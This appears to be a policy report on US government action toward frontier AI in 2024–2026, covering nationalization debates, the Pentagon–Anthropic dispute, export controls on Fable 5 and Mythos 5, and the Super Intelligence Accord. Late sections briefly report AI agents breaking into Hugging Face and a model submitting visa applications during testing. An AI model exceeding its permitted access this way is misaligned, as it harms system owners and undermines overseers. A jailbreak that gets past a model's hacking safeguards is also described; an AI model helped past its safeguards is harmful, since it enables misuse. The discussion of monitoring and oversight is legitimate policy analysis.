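The most forceful option is to seize a company's data centers, models or entire business. The workshop's historical data contained no case of the government nationalizing a company midway through a project. A former engineer at a frontier AI company, writing as jhallard in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, assumes a determined government could overcome the legal obstacles but doubts it would like the result. Chips and buildings are easy to seize, but much of what keeps a company at the frontier is the unwritten knowledge of a few researchers. Many of them are already rich, and California law lets them leave for a competitor.

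In jhallard's imagined case, the government forces a company to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. Employees work less hard, a few important researchers leave, and investors worry about political risk. The company can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats and classified work in return. Security clearances then divide the staff. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

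This thought experiment is about one company resisting while its competitors remain free. It would apply less well if the government took over all the leading companies at once, because researchers would have fewer places to go. An intelligence explosion would also weaken the argument. If AI was doing most of the research, the government would depend less on human researchers, so seizing a company might become practical at about the time it was most tempting.

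### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest real test began with a disagreement over how finished models could be used. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

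That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude was not safe for either purpose. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, based on facts that neither side disputes.

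On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, using a power Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

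Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the economy, not to "extort American companies," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon had chosen to punish Anthropic rather than compel it. But on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defense, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it.

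Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and it got opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

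The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force, and the litigation continues. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. An appeal in the San Francisco case was also open in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

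Seventeen former officials from both parties have supported Anthropic, warning that the Washington ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The Pentagon's defenders reply that a military cannot base its plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank).

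The Pentagon could do without Claude because it had other suppliers, as Hegseth had told Anthropic in February. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. During an intelligence explosion, one company might pull so far ahead that it had no substitute. Excluding that company would then hurt the government more than the company, so the government would be more tempted to force the company to cooperate.

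Three participants in the 2025 workshop argued that the political climate did not support legal compulsion. Within about a year, Hegseth, a cabinet member, threatened to use it over two contract clauses. That is a reason to raise the workshop's 3% estimate somewhat, although he wanted to use an existing model, not direct the development of a new one.

The dispute is weaker evidence about speed, because neither side was arguing about how quickly Anthropic should build better models and nobody had warned the Pentagon of an intelligence explosion. The Pentagon did treat a developer's safety limits as an obstacle to military power, which suggests that a project under its control might not be cautious. But those limits restricted what the military could do with a working model. A model that might escape control would threaten the military itself, and officers could take that danger more seriously.

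### The debate over public ownership

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, politicians were discussing public ownership of companies like Anthropic. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote on the public's behalf, appoint board members and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, calling the idea a "partnership in this revolution." Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already privately pitched a government stake to officials.

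David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would hasten a fusion of corporations and government. He thought America would gain little from beating China if it ended up with a Chinese-style system of social control. Lichtenberg objects on financial grounds that a government that bought shares in OpenAI might in effect be bailing it out, since the company's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

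Most of this debate was about who should profit from AI and who should hold power over it. A public fund could use its shareholder votes to slow a company down, but its dividends would depend on the company's success, so millions of voters would have a financial reason to oppose a pause.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) come closer to proposing a takeover that slows development. They would turn the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Institutions like the national laboratories would do the research, and public utilities would run the data centers. The agencies would stop competing over ever larger training runs, limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, and give up the goal of replacing people with AGI.

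The plan shows that nationalization need not lead to a race, but it depends on the AI company failing financially. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably be attracting investors. The government would then have to buy or seize something extremely valuable, and persuading officials to use it less would be much harder.

### Would a state project go faster or slower?

A single project could be more careful than several competing companies. A company that pauses today risks losing customers, staff and investors to its competitors. If the government controlled all American frontier development, its project could pause without any domestic competitor overtaking it. The government could also promise a foreign rival that every American developer would stop, which no company can do.

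Hastings-Woodhouse describes the safeguards a careful centralized project would need, without taking a position on whether centralization is wise. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models. The project would set risk thresholds beyond which development had to halt, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Developers would have to make a positive case that each new stage was safe before starting it. The board would also set limits on automated research, which would give it direct control over the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

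These safeguards would work only if the project's leaders were willing to use them. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a government project would aim mainly to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and therefore urges its leaders to keep the option of abandoning that aim. But the commission's proposal makes racing the purpose of the program. Leaders hired by Congress to win a race would find it hard to report that they should stop. The original Manhattan Project was started to build the bomb before Germany did, and it continued after Germany was defeated.

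Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. In the trust dilemma they describe, a national crash program would be about the clearest sign that the United States did not intend to hold back. China would have reason to start its own program or sabotage the American one, even if the Americans privately planned to be careful. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* notes that even overconfident predictions of a government project could lead other countries to start one.

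Putting the most powerful AI under a single chain of command endangers democracy. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and then ask a court for protection. A government laboratory would have much less freedom to refuse. A board that answered to Congress would help, but a president in a hurry might not wait for Congress to create one.

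Whether a takeover sped AI up or slowed it down would depend largely on what caused it. Five of the 11 workshop participants thought a military adversary's breakthrough would make legal compulsion more likely, while only one mentioned a sudden disaster as a reason to nationalize a company. If they are right, officials would most likely seize control when they felt they were losing a race, and would then want to speed up AI development.

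A national security establishment that took over AI development might still slow it by accident. Military control could exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading companies, and new security rules would take time to put in place. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers would probably be the first to resign, so such a delay would do little for safety.

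## How the United States has pursued AI dominance since 2024

The forecasters and experts at the 2025 workshop thought fear of China was the strongest reason to expect a government AI project. That fear already shapes everyday American policy. Joe Biden's administration spoke of leadership in AI, while Donald Trump's speaks of dominance. The two administrations disagreed sharply about safety rules, but both wanted American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

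### Biden's memorandum

In October 2024 Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI. His economic adviser, Lael Brainard, said in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security.

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that without government support, American developers might soon be unable to match their competitors' spending on research. He told agencies to bring in foreign AI experts quickly and to streamline permits for data centers and the power plants and cables that serve them. Both steps would speed up American development. To protect that development, he also told intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain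 that foreign governments could attack.

The memorandum also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They would also check whether a model could behave maliciously on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models" with such dangerous abilities. That last item comes close to the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. But developers could decline the tests, and the institute would respond to an alarming result by informing the developer and recommending precautions.

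The AI race with China was official US policy before Trump returned to office. Biden argued that losing the American lead would erode safety and democratic norms around the world, so even a president who worried about AI could see a slowdown as dangerous. His AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, had been at the center of efforts to stay ahead of China, according to the interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*.

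### Trump's orders and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In that order, Biden had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with potential military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He told officials to suspend, revise or cancel any remaining measures from Biden's order that obstructed this policy, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The new order provided no money and did not mention loss of control. Its direct effect on the speed of AI development was probably modest, because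 Biden's order had not limited how capable a model could be.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris in February. In *Remarks* (2025), Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety." He promised to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and to block adversaries from obtaining AI that could threaten Americans. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). The speech did not provide funding or order any action. Vance also said that not every concern about safety should "go out the window," as Hodges (2025) quotes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

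The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In its introduction, three of Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, write that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it as it won the space race. The plan consists mostly of recommendations to agencies. To speed up development, it recommends exempting data centers from some environmental reviews, offering federal land for them, and expanding the power grid. To hold back rivals, it recommends using location-tracking features on AI chips to catch smuggling, and restricting exports of components for chipmaking machines. It also recommends that the Pentagon arrange priority access to private computing power for use in a national emergency.

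Some of the plan could also help with safety. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes a military research program on understanding and controlling AI. It also proposes that the government test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed both proposals. However, the stated purpose of the research program is to make AI predictable enough to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

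The plan never mentions superintelligence, AI that improves itself, or people losing control of AI (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduces its recommendations). The closest it comes is a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks." Within days, a commentator in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticized the plan for ignoring AGI and superintelligence, which would make AI's decisions even harder to understand.

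The omission affects which warnings would reach the president. The plan directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects and to compare how quickly rival militaries and spy agencies adopt AI. It has no matching instruction to track how far American companies have automated their own research. An administration that followed the plan would be better prepared to detect faster progress in China than an intelligence explosion started by an American company.

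### Science, state laws and chips

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. His order directed the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, then train models and AI agents to automate parts of research. Only Congress could provide new money for the program. Its priority fields included nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, so it was not a project to build AGI. Still, faster research on semiconductors could eventually produce better chips for AI, and the program gives the government its own reason to want AI that can do science.

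The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump made another attempt in December with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which again gave national "dominance" as its purpose. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

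A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's immediate effect was mainly to discourage new ones. Some state laws could provide warning of an intelligence explosion. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If courts struck down such laws or Congress overrode them, and nothing replaced them, companies would be freer to move quickly and the public would know less about what they were doing.

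Chip exports are the clearest exception to the policy of denying China advanced AI. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China from 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a rule limiting exports to much of the rest of the world. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May, days before companies had to comply. The administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but by August it was allowing them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote a rule to permit those sales.

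Supporters of chip sales to China argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and help fund American chipmakers' research. Critics replied that Chinese developers lacked computing power more than anything else. Whoever is right, a government that cared only about its lead over China would have found it hard to approve the sales.

| Measure | Effect on American development | Effect on rivals |
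|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Faster, through visas and permits, with voluntary tests | Protection against spying |
| Trump's AI order, January 2025 | Fewer rules, no funding | None directly |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Declares an aim | Declares an aim |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Faster, through permits, land and power | Proposes tighter chip controls |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Faster, mainly in other sciences | None directly |
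| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Discourages state rules | None |
| Chip sales to China, 2025–26 | More revenue for chipmakers | Helps them |

### How the race argument works

The argument begins with the claim that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits. On this view, the United States' position relative to China is what matters. If an American company spends six months making a model safer, China has gained six months, whatever the company learned. The delay from caution is easy to state, but the calculation leaves out the benefit, which is a lower risk of losing control. The simplest game models of an AI race also omit this benefit.

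Officials can use the race to argue for speed whether their country is behind and has to catch up or ahead and has to stay there. At a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, Trump said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and promised the companies more help with electricity and permits (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*, 2025). A large lead could equally be a reason to give up some of that lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

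The United States cut its spending on space after winning the race to the Moon. Nobody has defined what winning the AI race would mean, so there is no agreed moment when slowing down becomes safe. An intelligence explosion might make victory seem close for the first time, and leaders would then find it even harder to stop.

The argument also assumes that China is racing toward the same goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in an interview with Douthat (2026), *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it was hard to call the competition a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If Chan is right, an American pause would do less harm to the United States than the argument implies, at least until China changed its goals. But American policy might cause that change, since Chinese leaders can read official American plans to beat China in AI.

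### The case for speed and the critics' reply

The administration has serious reasons for its policy, including economic growth. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion expected to be spent on AI worldwide in 2028. At the September dinner, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the country through 2028. Strict rules could drive some of that investment elsewhere and delay new medicines and materials. These losses were more certain than an intelligence explosion, which was still a hypothesis in early 2025.

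The military case also holds without superintelligence. Ordinary improvements in AI can help an army analyze intelligence, find weaknesses in an enemy's computers and control drones. A president who let China get well ahead in all three would be taking a real risk. Biden made much the same point in his memorandum.

Vance also argued that the companies asking most loudly for regulation often already dominate the market, and that officials should ask whether a safety rule would protect the public or the company. This suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a startup. But an administration that thinks this way will discount a warning from an AI company, even if the company is sincere and has the best evidence.

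Critics answer that the companies also influence policy toward fewer rules. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argue in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* (2026) that a few technology executives can hold up or approve White House decisions on AI. At the September dinner, Sergey Brin of Google thanked Trump for supporting the companies "instead of fighting with them." Officials have as much reason to distrust a company when it opposes rules as when it requests them. Vance's suspicion also applies much less to a limit on the largest training runs, which would mostly restrict the incumbents.

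Mehta and Williams also question whether light regulation serves American dominance, since AI companies need people to adopt their products and most Americans want more regulation even if it slows innovation. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a broader conflict among American policymakers' goals of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive, which he thinks partly work against one another. On that view, the administration still faces this conflict after choosing speed, because it has to answer to voters.

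### Would the policy survive a warning?

Positions taken before a crisis are easy to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a frightened president could revoke Trump's just as quickly. Officials also aimed their speeches about dominance partly at investors, European regulators and Republican voters, who had not asked what the government would do if AI began to improve itself. Because the administration has never taken a position on loss of control, it may find it easier to adopt one, since it would not have to admit a mistake.

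Other results of the policy would be harder to undo. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers that the government encouraged them to build, and a long pause would leave much of that capacity idle. Officials chosen for deregulation may also know little about writing rules. A president who wanted to slow AI down would need inspectors, legal powers and reliable measurements of automated research, and a government that had spent its first year removing barriers would have few of these.

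The policy first came under real pressure in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. By May, Axios reported that new AI capabilities had forced even the administration's most committed deregulators to accept exceptions, although beating China remained an "existential priority." In June, Mehta and Williams concluded that Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. The two judgments are compatible because officials became more willing to examine dangerous models before release, a smaller change than deciding that companies should stop building stronger ones.

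Mythos was a warning about hacking, and a credible warning about loss of control could have a different effect. Vance has come closer than most American leaders to saying how he would respond. In a May 2025 interview, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His answer was much more open than his Paris speech, and it suggests that evidence about China's intentions could matter as much to him as evidence about the AI.

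## What restraint the US government has imposed since April 2026

Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to limit the model's use. In April 2026 it announced that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before hackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 software companies after consulting US security agencies. The restriction was voluntary and applied only to access. Anthropic went on building stronger models and had a successor ready within two months.

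Mythos alarmed officials, but they also wanted to use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives to discuss the danger. The White House looked for ways around its own ban on Anthropic so that federal agencies could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*.

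In May the White House considered having the Pentagon test any AI model that federal, state or local governments wanted to use. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. Axios pointed out that many of the ideas under discussion had been in Biden's revoked order. Economic and technology advisers worried about delaying new products, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

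### The order of June 2

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with the heads of leading technology companies present, but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). Technology executives had objected to the draft, and Trump cancelled after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, became involved.

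The order Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The main difference was that the government would get access to a new model up to 30 days before other outsiders, instead of 90. Some officials had wanted to make early access compulsory. Sacks secured both the shorter period and the voluntary terms, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

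Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then choose to give the government early access to such a model and help select the trusted partners who will get it next. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defense tools, including covered models where appropriate.

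The order is a light form of oversight. Mehta and Williams of CSIS doubted that it would change much in practice, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. That center, the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, had only 20 to 30 full-time employees.

The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could do AI research on its own but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Biden's 2024 memorandum had included the ability to do AI research in its tests.

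Trump also included a clause stating that that section of the order did not authorize compulsory licenses for developing or releasing AI models. Sacks and another White House adviser, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for the clause. But it did not limit the powers that agencies already had under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a license.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

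On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the model's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

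On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the demand in several calls. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone's access to both models by about 10 p.m. Its older models remained available.

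The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

### Conflicting explanations

According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a serious jailbreak, and officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government reluctantly imposed the controls only after Amodei refused.

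Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick had given no details of the danger, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

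Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the company's old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Other explanations involve China. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The *Washington Post* traced the distrust to the weeks before Fable's launch. The government had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties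 to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If this account is right, the jailbreak gave officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

The order may also have been partly political. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it publicly. Sacks denied that it was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

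In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

All of these accounts concern what hackers, foreign governments or a defiant company might do. None describes officials fearing that the model would escape human control or speed up the research that produces its successors.

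### What export law could and could not do

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a company privately that it needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. To cover foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home countries.

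Chatting with an AI model probably does not count as an export. A user of Fable 5 receives answers but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country.

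Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible, because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government withdrew it.

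Whatever the courts might have decided, export law is poorly suited to stopping an intelligence explosion, because an American researcher who uses a model inside an American company exports nothing. Lutnick's order did not prevent Anthropic from training a stronger model, or from using Mythos 5 to help its American employees train one.

Under the order, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's two best models for two weeks, which may have slowed its research a little. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem, and that over time it would make foreign talent hard to recruit. A government could slow an American company considerably by keeping its foreign researchers away from its models. Nothing suggests that Lutnick intended to slow Anthropic, and he exempted its employees as soon as he began to relax the controls.

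An access restriction can even leave more computing power for research, because the developer needs fewer chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70% of computing power for customers relies on the same tradeoff to leave less for research. Lost sales would eventually leave the developer with less money for new chips, but an 18-day shutdown was probably too short for that to matter much.

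### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

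By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The classifier stopped the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, rapid reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments required the company to develop AI more slowly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a return to the status quo, with closer cooperation.

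The episode probably had more effect on how companies release models. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the government had ways to limit the spread of their models. The June 2 order was still voluntary in theory, but a company that ignored it now risked a letter like the one Anthropic got.

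The shutdown also gave US allies a reason to speed up, much as one country's precautions can provoke its rivals in a security dilemma. European politicians called for AI that Washington could not switch off. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticized his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. That would be a serious problem, because the companies have the best evidence of whether an intelligence explosion is under way. Anthropic had told officials and the public how dangerous Mythos was, and it was the only company whose models the government shut down.

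### The Accord and the task force

Over the summer, officials also had to deal with AI systems that did harmful things nobody had asked for. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*, so the Accord is not specifically about AI far beyond human ability.

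The companies promised to install internal controls, monitor their models, hire independent auditors and have their boards oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, or "morally binding," as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the Accord law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

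On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October the task force adopted a charter and told companies to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

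A task force led by the intelligence director could bring a warning to the president quickly. But the director also reports on what China is doing, so the same person may tell the president about both a dangerous American model and a threatening Chinese one.

The FTC was also investigating the companies for possible violations of consumer protection law, as it confirmed in October (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly requested documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Unlike the Accord, these demands carry legal force. Anthropic said the investigation could change how it designs its models. But the commission was relying on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which would be hard to apply to a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

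In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the government's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the staff's independence (carried by PBS News in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). Direct contact could help test results reach senior officials sooner, but it could also make testers more reluctant to deliver results that would embarrass an administration committed to AI dominance.

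### The December deadlines

The Accord had no timetable until December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on one. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. As of December 6 the commitments were still voluntary and nobody had set a date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

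These controls come closer to addressing loss of control of AI than the June measures did. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they are meant to monitor the alignment of models and keep them from entering computer systems unexpectedly. Both aims concern what an AI might do on its own, without the involvement of a hacker or foreign government.

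Auditors might therefore notice early signs of trouble inside a company. But the published commitments don't limit automated research, so a company would not have broken any promise if an auditor found that a well-behaved model was making its AI research ten times as fast.

| Measure | Type | Legally binding? | Did it limit AI research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview, April | Access restriction by the company | No | No |
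| Trump's cybersecurity order, June 2 | Oversight | No | No |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Access restriction | Yes | Slightly at most, by excluding foreign employees |
| Anthropic's promises to the government, June 30 | Oversight | Unclear | No |
| Accord, September 29 | Oversight | No | No |
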